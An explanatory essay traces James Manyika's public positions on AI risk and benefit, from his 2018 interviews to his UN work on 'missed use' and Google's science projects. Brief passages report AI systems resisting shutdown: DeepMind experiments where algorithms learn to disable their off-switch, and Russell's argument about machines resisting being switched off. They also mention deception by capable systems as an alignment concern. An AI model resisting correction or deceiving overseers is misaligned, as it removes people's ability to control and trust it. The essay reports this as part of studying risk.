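# James Manyika on the risks and benefits of AI

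## Who James Manyika is and what he argued before 2023

James Manyika is a Zimbabwean-born computer scientist and former management consultant who is now a senior vice president of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. According to AI2050's *James Manyika*, he reports to the chief executive and oversees Google Research and Google Labs, where the company tries out new AI products. He argues publicly that people should pursue AI's benefits and deal with its risks at the same time. Futurism's *Bad things could happen* reports that he signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

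Manyika grew up in a segregated black township in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In 1989, as an undergraduate at the University of Zimbabwe, he began a project to build and train a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. He recalled in an early 2022 interview, Greylock's *social intelligence*, that the visiting researcher who suggested the project had been a student of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A Rhodes scholarship took him to Oxford, where he earned a doctorate in AI and robotics and taught mathematics and computer science. He then spent 26 years at the consulting firm McKinsey and became chairman of its economic research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. In early 2022 he moved to Google in the new post of senior vice president for technology and society.

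Manyika's background gives him both expertise in AI and a commercial interest in it. His doctorate gave him first-hand knowledge of the methods, although he has said that he "wandered off into other areas in business and economics". At McKinsey he had unusually good data on how companies use technology, and his clients included the founders and chief executives of large technology firms. His institute estimated that AI could be worth at least six trillion dollars a year, and he told Greylock that the estimate drew on research with people at Google and Microsoft. He also had ties to Google before he worked there. Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) listed him as a fellow of DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. At Google he can see systems before the public does, and he answers to the head of a company that sells them. He kept that job while holding public offices. When the Stanford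 Digital Economy Lab introduced him as an author in September 2024, he was a Google president, a co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and the vice-chair of the US National AI Advisory Committee.

A few terms are needed to follow Manyika's arguments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, while "narrow" AI does particular jobs such as playing chess. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend and value. If alignment fails, people fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them any longer. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Misuse is deliberate harmful use, such as deepfakes or attacks, and Manyika often pairs it with misapplication, the use of a system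 where it does not fit. Missed use, which matters in his later arguments, is the harm done when people do not use AI where it would help, or when it does not reach those who lack an alternative.

### A distant risk that somebody should work on

Ford interviewed 23 researchers and entrepreneurs for his book in 2018 and let each of them revise the edited text, so Manyika had a chance to reconsider his wording. Ford asked him whether a superintelligent machine might escape human control. Manyika answered that "somebody should be worrying about those questions—but not everybody". He thought such a machine was very far off and fairly unlikely, but he disagreed with people who put the probability at zero. He compared the question to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an enormous loss justifies some attention. But he did not want society "whipped up" about it, or for it to become a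 political issue. He thought the public should be concerned instead with safety, misuse, bias, jobs and the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions.

When he discussed safety in that interview, he already raised a modest version of the control problem. He asked how one stops a "runaway algorithm" and cited DeepMind experiments in simple simulated worlds showing that many algorithms could in theory learn to disable their own off-switch. He also worried that malicious uses of AI would be hard to detect because, unlike a nuclear test, which leaves seismic and radioactive traces, they may leave nothing an outsider would notice.

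Manyika said that no suitable framework for regulating AI existed and that somebody should be designing one. He argued that it should not start from the aim of stopping AI or putting the lid back on "a Pandora's box", because the technology was already out and its economic and social benefits were enormous. He opposed rules meant to slow development but supported rules on safety, privacy, transparency and wide access. Sorting rules by purpose helps less than it seems to, because a requirement to test a system before release is a safety rule that also causes delay. Manyika did not say how much delay a good purpose would justify.

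He was far more exact where he had data. His institute had split work into more than 2,000 tasks and mapped them onto some 800 US occupations. It found that existing technology could in principle automate about half of all work activities, but more than 90 per cent of the tasks in only about a tenth of occupations. In its middle scenario, up to 400 million jobs worldwide, about 15 per cent of the labour force, could disappear by 2030, with more than enough new jobs to replace them. Nobody could have produced comparable estimates for superintelligence, so his ranking of the dangers depended on a judgement about timing.

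In McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, Manyika talks with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whose book *Human Compatible* appeared in October 2019. The conversation's case for loss of control is Russell's, though readers sometimes meet it under Manyika's name. Russell argues that engineers have always built machines to pursue fixed objectives, that people cannot state their objectives completely, and that a capable machine with a wrong objective will resist being switched off because that would keep it from reaching its goal. His remedy is a machine that remains uncertain about what people want. Such a machine asks before it buys a 13-euro coffee, and it accepts the off-switch because a person reaching for it probably knows of some harm the machine has missed. Manyika mostly asks the questions, but he also says that AI could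 bring a "bountiful economy" and that he could imagine everything that would go well, which led him to ask what could go wrong.

Manyika gave his own views in *James Manyika on Global Economic and Technological Trends*, an interview during the Covid-19 pandemic with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. When the interviewer, Lucas Perry, first asked about the world's most important problems, Manyika named climate change, inequality and uneven development. He discussed catastrophic risk from AI only when Perry raised it. He did not think AGI was close, since researchers had yet to solve causal reasoning, transferring learning between tasks and higher-level cognition, but he refused to give a date because a single breakthrough could change the timeline. He called the dangers described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom "non-zero probability concerns" that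 deserved every effort, but said he was "not super worried" about them any time soon.

Manyika argued that people usually make a new technology safe by trying it, watching it fail and repairing it. With AGI, he said, "we may not have the opportunity to iterate in that same way", because nobody could undo the step once taken. He compared this to carbon dioxide, which is easy to put into the air and very hard to take out. He also expected the incentives to deploy AI to be overwhelming, partly for good reasons such as medical research, and thought that people in a rush might neglect the side effects without any malice.

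If there may be no second attempt, safety work has to come before capability. This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 objection to any rule meant to slow development, and he did not try to do so. He ended with a principle he has since repeated in various forms: "We can't pick one side or the other, we have to solve both." He argued that inequality is harder to reduce when there is no surplus to share, so giving up the opportunities makes the problems worse. This is persuasive for inequality but less so for loss of control. A richer society could pay for more research, but wealth alone would not make a powerful system easier to correct.

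### The "conditional yes" of 2022

Manyika gave the fullest account of his position before 2023 in *Getting AI Right*, his introduction to an issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. As guest editor, he assembled the issue's 25 essays largely before he moved to Google. The introduction came out in April 2022, shortly after the move.

Manyika separates two kinds of difficulty. The first is that existing systems behave unsafely or not as intended, produce biased or toxic output, state falsehoods, intrude on privacy or cannot explain their results. All of these can make the public lose trust in AI. The second is what AI could not yet do, such as reason about causes, use common sense or learn from a single example. These are limits on capability, though they are easily mistaken for dangers. Overcoming them would lead to more powerful AI, which Manyika wants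 for science and for problems such as disease, but it would also bring closer the questions of control that he takes up near the end. He notes growing agreement among leading researchers that people should prepare for AGI whether or not it is imminent.

He worries more about competition in this essay than in the earlier interviews. He writes that the commercial value of narrow AI alone is enough to ensure intense competition between companies and between countries. Drawing on work by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, he warns that this competition may hinder responsible development, particularly safety, because safety requires rivals to cooperate. His argument is about incentives and does not depend on when AGI arrives. Later in the essay he refers to "destabilizing race conditions".

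He reports two opinions on control. Some researchers think the concern is overblown given the nature of AI. Others think existential risks are a long way off but that research on control must begin now and must shape how people build more powerful systems. Manyika does not choose between them, though his views in earlier interviews were close to the second. The essay does not mention the view that the danger might be near. He says more about why alignment is hard. Human preferences change, philosophers disagree about which preferences ought to count, and several varieties of AGI might emerge, some built without the alignment methods their critics would prefer. He also proposes in passing that anyone who asks how good AI is should ask "compared to what?", a question he later applied much more widely.

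The essay ends by asking whether AI is worth it. If it is not, Manyika says, the logical response would be to stop developing and deploying it, which "hardly seems realistic" given the money, the strategic stakes, the competition and the technology's usefulness. His answer is a "conditional yes", provided that people confront the hard problems and get them right. He did not think they were doing so. Manyika, who had just joined Google, wrote that effort and money were "disproportionately focused on commercial applications and the economic potential of AI".

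He repeated the answer in *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"*, a companion interview with Heather Struntz (2022), an editor at the Academy, calling his yes "contingent" on getting several things right. Asked for the first one or two, he named making powerful AI safe and worthy of public trust, and directing it to where it helps humanity most, so that the gains do not go only to the few people, companies and countries in the lead. He said the stakes were high in both directions. His list of what could go wrong included bias, privacy, jobs, security and great-power competition, but not loss of control.

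Manyika's support for going ahead with AI is conditional, which would normally imply opposing it if the condition fails. He does not draw that conclusion, and he makes it difficult to draw because the only alternative he considers is stopping everything, which he sets aside as impractical. He does not discuss a slower pace or a halt at some agreed level of danger. His condition therefore works as a list of duties for people who will go ahead anyway.

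### Ten hard problems, then five

The list grew out of a thought experiment that Russell had put to a panel some years before. He asked them to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society, and to explain what happened. Manyika brought the question to AI2050, a philanthropic initiative he co-chairs with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and compiled a list of the problems people would have had to solve. A version existed by February 2022. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, as updated in June 2023, has ten entries in four groups. He later condensed them to five for "Getting AI Right: A 2050 Thought Experiment", his essay in *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and democracy that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published in September 2024. The table's last column shows which of the five covers the same subject.

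| AI2050 group | Hard problem | Item in the 2024 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Overcome the scientific limits on more powerful AI, including AGI | 1. More capable, safer and trustworthy AI |
| Capabilities | 2. Fix failings in safety, security, accuracy and fairness | 1. More capable, safer and trustworthy AI |
| Capabilities | 3. Control and align increasingly powerful AI and eventually AGI | 5. Alignment with increasingly powerful AI |
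| Impact | 4. Use AI on great challenges such as health and climate | 2. Benefits for all |
| Impact | 5. Solve the economic challenges, including the future of work | 2. Benefits for all |
| Impact | 6. Widen access to AI and participation in its development | 2. Benefits for all |
| Responsibility | 7. Research and deploy AI responsibly in different settings | 3. Responsible development, use and governance |
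| Responsibility | 8. Manage misuse, competition and coordination among states and companies | 3. Responsible development, use and governance |
| Co-evolution | 9. Adapt institutions, education and infrastructure | 4. Being human in the age of AI |
| Co-evolution | 10. Work out what it means to be human alongside AI | 4. Being human in the age of AI |

Alignment is third of the ten problems, in the same group as the pursuit of AGI. Manyika's examples under it include goals that people specify wrongly, systems that rewrite themselves and catastrophic risks. The eighth problem covers politics, including treaties that states can verify and ways to avoid a race at the expense of safety, although in 2018 he had wanted to keep the subject out of politics. The main change in structure in the 2024 version is that alignment has its own heading, separate from the general work on capable and safe AI.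 The other four headings closely follow the four groups of 2022.

For each of the five, he names markers of progress, which Wladawsky-Berger (2024) summarises in detail. One marker under benefits is that AI assists workers more than it displaces them, and one under governance is that countries have adopted harmonised standards. The alignment markers include testing for new capabilities before anyone achieves them, ways to deal with deception by capable systems, and protocols agreed in advance for the emergence of superintelligence. None of the alignment markers has a number or a deadline, so two people could disagree about whether a laboratory had met them.

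Benefits and risks appear throughout as items on one agenda, and success in 2050 requires both curing diseases and preventing misuse. This is because the question starts from the good outcome and works backwards to its conditions. The method is good for finding things that people might neglect, such as the countries that do not build AI, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the good outcome is. Manyika speaks of AI as a "net positive", which implies subtracting harms from benefits, but he doesn't give the size of either or propose how to weigh them against each other.

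The omission matters most where two tasks compete, as they would if work on making AI more powerful (the first problem) got ahead of work on controlling it (the third). Manyika comes closest to setting priorities in a note on the word "solve", which can mean making enough progress to "stay significantly ahead" of the challenges as AI advances. On that reading, alignment has to stay ahead of capability. He does not say who should hold back, or for how long, if alignment falls behind.

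## 2023: Google's public case for AI and his signature on the extinction statement

On 5 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Manyika told a conference in San Francisco that AI came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Robison (2022) reports in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* that Manyika's examples were the effect on labour markets, systems that do not work as expected, and deliberate misuse. He said that he and many of his peers would welcome regulation. He added that his own job was "not so much to monitor" Google's teams as to help them build useful technology responsibly.

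ChatGPT made that job harder because Google now had to explain how it could speed up and still be careful. Google's researchers had published the transformer in 2017, the design behind such chatbots, but the company had mostly kept the technology inside existing products such as search. Gerrit De Vynck, who profiled Manyika for *The Washington Post* in August 2023, writes that Google rushed to catch up by launching its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

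Google described its approach to AI as "bold and responsible". An early form of the phrase appeared in *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)* (Manyika, Dean and colleagues, 2023), a letter of 16 January that described innovations Google was developing and delivering "boldly and responsibly". Manyika signed the letter with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, Jeff Dean, who led much of its AI research, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Marian Croak, the vice president for responsible AI. According to De Vynck, the phrase grew out of months of discussion in a small group that included all five. Executives then used it in every interview on AI and in the company's quarterly financial reports.

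The letter lists nine ways AI can do harm, including bias, misinformation, weaker cybersecurity, harmful use, and release "too early or with insufficient testing". The list does not include extinction or loss of control. The five executives also say they want to work in ways that "help shape but don't slow down innovation" that can benefit society. But a company that worries about releasing systems too early must sometimes release them later, and the letter gives no rule for deciding when. Manyika's 2018 remarks on regulation did not give one either.

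By May he was openly acknowledging the conflict. In *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* (2023), a post published on 10 May to accompany his talk at Google's annual developer conference, he wrote of a "natural tension" between boldness and responsibility and said it was critical to "embrace that tension productively". He argued that, in the long term, a company can be bold only if it has been responsible from the start. That is plausible, since a company that has lost the public's trust will find it hard to launch anything ambitious, but competitors exert pressure within months. In Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023), an interview published five days later, Meghan McCarty Carino asked him whether a race with Microsoft and OpenAI was conducive to responsibility. "I don't know about race," he replied, and said that Google was proceeding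 at its own pace. A year earlier, in his *Dædalus* essay, he had warned of "destabilizing race conditions".

### Universal Translator, misinformation and surveillance

At the conference, Manyika illustrated the tension with Universal Translator, an experimental service for dubbing videos into other languages. According to his account in Slator's *Google AI Dubbing*, the system first translated what the speaker said. Other models then reproduced the speaker's style and tone in the new language and changed the picture so that the lips matched the new words. Manyika played a clip from an online college course in English and then in Spanish. TechEBlog's *Google Universal Translator AI Lip Sync Change Language* quotes him as saying that Google was seeing "promising results in course completion rates".

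Only the translation step ties the finished video to what the speaker said. Given a different script, the same voice and lip models would produce a deepfake, a fabricated recording of a real person. A viewer could not tell from the video whether the words were faithful or whether the speaker had agreed to them. Manyika himself raised this danger on stage. Google responded by building in guardrails against misuse, promising watermarks and opening the service only to "authorized partners". Slator noted that Manyika did not name the experts who might use it.

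These limits meant that students whose colleges were not partners could not have their lectures dubbed. They kept Google's own tool out of the wrong hands but could do little about the overall supply of deepfakes, because they did not apply to other companies. Slator quoted a Twitter user who predicted that the technology would be "available everywhere anyway", and TechSpot pointed out that the Chinese company Tencent was already offering to make convincing deepfakes. Axios' *Startup's AI app dubs videos in different languages* (2023) reported that October on Lipdub, a free iPhone app from the startup Captions that dubbed a person's video into any of 28 languages, in their own voice and with matching lips. Users had to film themselves on their phones with only their face in view, which made it harder to fake a video of somebody else. Still, within five months of Manyika's demonstration, anybody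 with an iPhone could use the technique that Google had reserved for partners.

In Marketplace's *Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI* (2023), Manyika said misinformation was "very much on our minds" and that Google asked itself whether it should release something just because it could. When McCarty Carino asked whether technology companies had a duty to build tools to counter the harms their other tools introduce, he pointed to Google's work on watermarks but said companies alone would not be enough and governments would need to be involved.

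The tools he described mostly help people judge what they see. One, called "About this image", shows when and where a picture or similar ones may first have appeared online, and whether news or fact-checking sites have discussed it. The tool would link his example, a fake photograph of a staged moon landing, to articles identifying it as AI-generated. A watermark helps only if the image's maker or the software adds one, and people who want to deceive can choose software that doesn't.

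Manyika's post also mentions a classifier that could detect synthetic speech with nearly 99 per cent accuracy. Google measured that on speech from its own model, AudioLM, so the figure does not show how well the classifier would work on speech from other models. When fakes are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce a large share of false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 recordings are fake and the detector is wrong one time in a hundred on both real and fake recordings, it will catch 99 of the fakes but also flag 99 genuine recordings, so half of its alarms will be false.

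The post says only that AI could worsen existing problems "such as unfair bias". Manyika spoke more vividly to De Vynck, drawing on his childhood under a white government in Rhodesia that excluded the black majority from office and from white neighbourhoods. After that government fell in 1980, he was one of the first black pupils at Prince Edward School, and went there under police escort. "I know what a discriminatory system can do," he said of technology in the hands of such a government. He mentioned facial recognition and added, "Think of what they could have done with that."

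This differs from what engineers usually mean by bias, which is that a system makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. A facial recognition system that made no mistakes would have served the Rhodesian police better than a flawed one. Only limits on who could use such systems, and for what, could have protected people from a government that wanted to discriminate. In the profile, Manyika names the danger but does not say what limits he would set.

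### What he signed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...". The *Statement on AI Risk* lists "James Manyika, SVP, Research, Technology and Society, Google-Alphabet" among the AI scientists rather than the "other notable figures". His name was already on a copy of the page archived on 31 May. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff checked signatures by email or personal contact, and the Center told Business Insider that it took additional steps for well-known names (*AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war*). De Vynck also reports that Manyika signed.

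Hassabis and Croak also signed, so the statement had the support of at least three of the five people behind Google's January letter. That letter had listed nine kinds of risk without mentioning extinction. Manyika had not raised the subject in his May interviews either. On 12 May McCarty Carino reminded him that some leaders in the field were warning about the destruction of civilisation, and asked what kept him up at night. He named inaccurate, toxic or biased outputs, then misuse, then "second-order effects" that society had not yet understood. He did not say that these effects included a catastrophe, though the term is broad enough to cover one.

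Signatories agree that AI poses a risk of extinction and that reducing it should be a priority for governments and others, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not say how likely extinction is, when it might happen or how it would come about, and it does not call for a pause or a law. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, on why the organisers deliberately kept it brief. They did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. They wanted people who disagreed about the dangers and the remedies to be able to sign the same text, and more than 350 people signed. Hendrycks described it as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private.

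That description does not quite fit Manyika, who had said in print in 2018 that somebody, though not everybody, should worry about controlling superintelligent machines. That view is consistent with signing the statement, so his signature is not evidence that he had come to think the danger more likely or nearer. It does show that he now thought the danger deserved more attention. In 2018 he had not wanted AI control to become a political issue, which a global priority on a level with nuclear war would almost certainly be.

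A far more demanding open letter had appeared two months earlier, on 22 March. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that outsiders be able to verify the pause, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Cheddar reported that leaders at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft did not sign and rejected a voluntary pause. Manyika told Marketplace in May that he understood the sentiment and shared many of the concerns, but that it was "not clear to me that that's the way to address them". The only alternatives he named were investing in responsibility and moving when Google thought its systems were ready.

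Manyika does not appear to have explained in public why he signed the May statement. De Vynck mentions the signature in the profile but gives no reason for it. Lila Ibrahim, who signed as chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction are "not zero" and that anything more exact would be "just me guessing". She said it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. Manyika had described the odds in much the same way during the pandemic, and since 2024 he has said more about how likely he thinks loss of control is. He plausibly signed for reasons like Ibrahim's, but this is a guess.

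### "Bad things could happen"

In his August interview with De Vynck, Manyika called AI "an amazing, powerful, transformational technology" and acknowledged that "bad things could happen". Futurism called this a "convenient and ultimately meaningless position", because it is compatible with almost any outcome. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had been a visiting researcher at Google, had a similar complaint about the phrase "bold and responsible", telling De Vynck that it "just sounds like a slogan".

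Manyika told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up" but means benefiting everybody, doing useful things and pushing the frontier to make AI useful. This definition partly answers Johnson, and Universal Translator shows that it could lead Google to hold a product back. But because it defines boldness as usefulness, it leaves out speed, which was the critics' concern.

Tamara Kneese, a senior researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, said Google's products, including Bard, were "already causing harm" and that the big companies were calling for regulation while "quickly shipping products with little to no oversight". Manyika told De Vynck that Google released products only when they were ready. He said Bard had launched on an older model with extra training and adjustment rather than on a stronger but unproven one.

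Choosing an older model probably reduced the chance of surprises, but Bard's record does not suggest that it was ready. In *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, CBS News' transcript of an April 2023 "60 Minutes" programme, Manyika asked Bard about inflation. It recommended five books, and the programme's staff later found that none existed. De Vynck cites a *Washington Post* investigation in which several chatbots, including Bard, recommended dangerously low-calorie diets, cigarettes and tapeworms for losing weight. Google was still calling Bard an "experiment" in August, when it was available in 40 languages.

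Manyika told Marketplace that half the world thought Google was moving too slowly on AI and the other half thought it too fast, and that its pace felt "about right to us". Complaints from both sides do not show that the pace was right. People who want products sooner and people who fear harm are objecting to different things, and one group may be right.

McCarty Carino also asked why the public should trust Google when several members of its AI ethics team had left on bad terms. Manyika praised Google's culture of internal debate and its yearly reports on its AI principles, but conceded that the company did not always get things right. The best-known departures came before he arrived. Google fired Timnit Gebru in 2020 after she published a paper arguing that racism and sexism in training data could carry over into its AI, and it later fired her co-author, Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell told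 De Vynck that the company had "lost a lot of the benefit of the doubt".

Mitchell had already challenged a claim Manyika made on "60 Minutes". The presenter, Scott Pelley, told viewers that one Google program had adapted on its own after people prompted it in Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that with very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". According to BuzzFeed News, Mitchell pointed to a paper by Google researchers showing that Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of the very large body of text used to train the program, PaLM. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called Manyika's remark an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim", asked how anyone had tested "all of Bengali", and said that the remark ignored or hid the Bengali in the training data.

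Google's spokesman, Jason Post, said the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said it had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or answer questions, and the model had picked up those abilities on its own. On this evidence, Pelley made the false statement, and the ability Manyika described was real in some form. Bender's criticism of Manyika's wording still holds, because he gave no measure of how well the program translated and did not mention the data that made it possible. One of the AI risks listed in the January letter he had signed is creating an impression of capabilities that a system does not have.

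Mitchell thought that belief in such "magic" properties served Google's public relations, and some people suspected that the extinction statement did too. Fast Company Middle East's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* reported that critics doubted whether the signatories were acting in good faith. A warning that a product might end humanity can make the product sound impressive and draw attention away from harms already happening. Manyika's role at Google gives the suspicion some basis. Kent Walker, who runs Google's lobbying and legal teams, praised him to De Vynck as "a very thoughtful external spokesperson for us", and the two were meeting politicians together to discuss regulation.

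There are good reasons to doubt that publicity explains the statement as a whole. Its signatories included the university researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Manyika had talked about the control problem for years before he had any Google product to promote. If he meant his signature as marketing, he made little use of it, since the risks he discussed in his own posts and interviews that year were mainly misinformation, bias, misuse and jobs.

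## Since 2024: the benefits he points to and the risk of not using AI

Google's limits on its dubbing service in 2023 left some students without translated lectures. Manyika now calls this kind of loss "missed use," an idea he credits to colleagues from poorer countries on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

### Where the idea came from

The Secretary-General convened the body in October 2023. Manyika co-chaired it with Carme Artigas, who had led digital policy in the Spanish government. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, so Manyika did not formally speak for Google. Speaking at Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, in December 2024, he described how the members discussed risks. Those from the West talked about misapplication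 and misuse, he said, while colleagues from the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, insisted on adding missed use.

In May 2026 he told the technology journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, that the idea "actually got written into the recommendations". The term "missed uses" appears in the executive summary of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but not in its seven recommendations. Those are for a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build countries' capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. In the summary, the body's members define missed uses as a failure to take up and share AI's benefits, caused by distrust, lack of capacity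 or ineffective governance. They then turn to AI's "other risks", so they did count missed use as a risk. The network, the fund and the data framework would all help to reduce it.

The definition includes ineffective governance as a cause of missed use. Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that without governance the benefits might never arrive, or might go to a handful of states, companies and individuals. That is nearly the opposite of the argument a company could easily make from missed use, that any rule delaying a product also delays its benefits. In their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the members wrote that the world could not rely on "the benevolence of a handful of technology companies", one of which employs Manyika. Their final list of economic risks includes both underuse and overuse of AI.

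They had evidence that the benefits were unevenly spread. None of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. From 2018 to 2023, foundations, most of them American, made grants for AI projects on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), but only a tenth of these grants went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries.

The SDGs are 17 goals on poverty, health, climate and other matters that UN member states adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030. The body treated progress towards them as a key measure of success. Manyika told Chatham House that, whatever one thinks of the goals, they are "the only expression that the world has" of the things it would like to improve. They have the advantage that every member state accepted them, whereas a company that picks its own idea of "AI for good" answers only to itself. But the list does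 not rank the goals, so it does not settle conflicts between them, such as when a data centre may help doctors but add to carbon emissions.

The General Assembly adopted a package containing some of the body's recommendations without a vote, after Russia and several other states tried to stop it at the last minute, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Manyika said the Assembly had voted for the package, with seven countries against, but he was probably thinking of a procedural vote on Russia's proposed amendment. By May 2026 he thought governments "haven't made much progress" in putting the agreed principles into practice.

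### "Compared to what?"

Manyika uses missed use to support a question he raised in passing in 2022. When people say AI is not good enough, he asks, "compared to what?" At Chatham House his example was tuberculosis. In most of the world, he said, 30 to 40 per cent of people with the disease go undiagnosed because their communities lack the resources to test for it. Google had worked on an AI tool to diagnose it, first in Zambia and then in India. He told Platformer that the same reasoning applies to American counties with few cancer specialists. He lives in San Francisco and accepts that AI may not match the doctors at Stanford's hospital, but many people have no such hospital nearby.

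A tool that finds 80 of every 100 cases is a poor replacement for a specialist who finds 90, but a great improvement where nobody would otherwise have looked. Manyika is right if the tool is compared with what patients would have without it. He also corrects a common bias, which is that people notice when a machine misdiagnoses a patient but rarely notice when a patient is never examined.

But the answer depends on choosing the right comparison. A health ministry with a fixed budget is usually choosing between an AI tool and other things it could buy, such as laboratory tests or nurses. A diagnosis also does little good if the patient cannot get the drugs. The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made a similar point in a footnote, asking for "rigorous assessment by domain experts" of AI's claimed benefits and a thorough look at the alternatives.

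Experts from the regions Manyika has in mind also worry about AI. In May 2024 the UN technology envoy's office surveyed 348 AI experts for the body and asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would grow over the next 18 months. On a scale of 1 to 5, African respondents averaged 4.26, and those from the UN's Western group, which includes the United States, averaged 3.93. Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned in 12 of the 14 areas. The widest gap, 3.88 against 3.53, was over inaccurate information in critical fields, such as misdiagnosis by medical AI. The results do not refute Manyika, because the sample came largely from the UN's contacts and respondents did not weigh harms against benefits in these questions. But they suggest that people with fewer alternatives may worry more about errors, perhaps because a second opinion is harder to get.

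The public seems more hopeful. In *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*, Capelouto (2026) reported that Manyika told an event in September 2026 that the Global South was "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than the West. The day after the event, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup had polled. GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (2026) drew a contrast similar to Manyika's from a Gallup survey with Microsoft. These findings fit his account, although a majority as large as 34 of 37 countries suggests that optimism is common well beyond poorer countries.

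"Compared to what?" is much less useful for harms to people who never chose the system. A patient who accepts an imperfect scan takes both the risk and the benefit, while a person whose voice a fraudster clones gets only the harm. Sometimes the comparison can include bystanders. Manyika also asks his question about driverless cars, and if they crash less often than human drivers, pedestrians gain as well as passengers. He said Waymo's cars had an incident rate "30 times better" than a typical driver's, but not which incidents he was counting. When a system helps one group and harms another, however, a net benefit gives the harmed group no reason to agree to it. The advisory body's members made this complaint about leaving AI to a few developers and their home countries, because people would have its effects imposed on them without "any say in the decisions".

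The argument also does not transfer easily from one kind of AI to another. A tuberculosis tool does one job, and a clinic can adopt it without anyone building a more powerful general system. The benefit to patients is therefore a good reason to deploy that tool, but not by itself a reason to accept the dangers of every other system. Manyika could reply that the same research produces both kinds of AI, which is sometimes true, but he would need to show it case by case.

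### The evidence from science and health

Manyika (2026) wrote in a September post, *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives*, that "the true measure of AI is who it helps". Most of the numbers he gives are for how many people use a system or live where it works, which is easier to count than how many it helps.

His favourite example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Google DeepMind (2024) says that finding one structure by X-ray crystallography costs about $100,000 and can take years. The AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures for free. He often pairs it with Flood Hub, Google's service for forecasting river floods. The 2023 figures below come from the advisory body's interim report. The later ones come from Manyika's interviews and *AI is transforming science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026).

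| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers using AlphaFold | over 1 million | 2.3 million | over 3 million (February); up to 3.5 million (May) |
| Reach of flood forecasts | over 80 countries | over 100 countries, 700 million people | over 150 countries, over 2 billion people |

AlphaFold has the better evidence of an effect. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimentally determined protein structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than a baseline of other structural biology research. The increase is surprising because a prediction tool might reduce the need for experiments. However, this is an association, and productive laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner. Manyika and Hassabis add that more than a third of the database's users work in low- and middle-income countries, which supports Manyika's claim that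 free access spreads the benefit.

For floods, two billion is the number of people who live in the places covered, not the number who received a warning or escaped a flood because of one. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, two Google executives, Matias and Brandt (2026), say the company can predict river floods up to seven days ahead but concede that prediction alone cannot prevent people from losing their homes. Manyika has also made the growth sound faster than it was. He told Platformer in May 2026 that the work had gone "from a cold start two and a half years ago" to 150 countries, but his own UN body had reported AI flood warnings in over 80 countries by December 2023.

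The health example closest to missed use is diabetic retinopathy, a treatable cause of blindness. Google and its partners built a model to detect it in patients who might not otherwise be screened regularly. By February 2026 the model had done 600,000 screenings, and partnerships in India and Thailand were to add at least six million over the next decade. Manyika and Hassabis also mention monsoon forecasts that the Indian government sent to 38 million farmers to help them decide when to plant.

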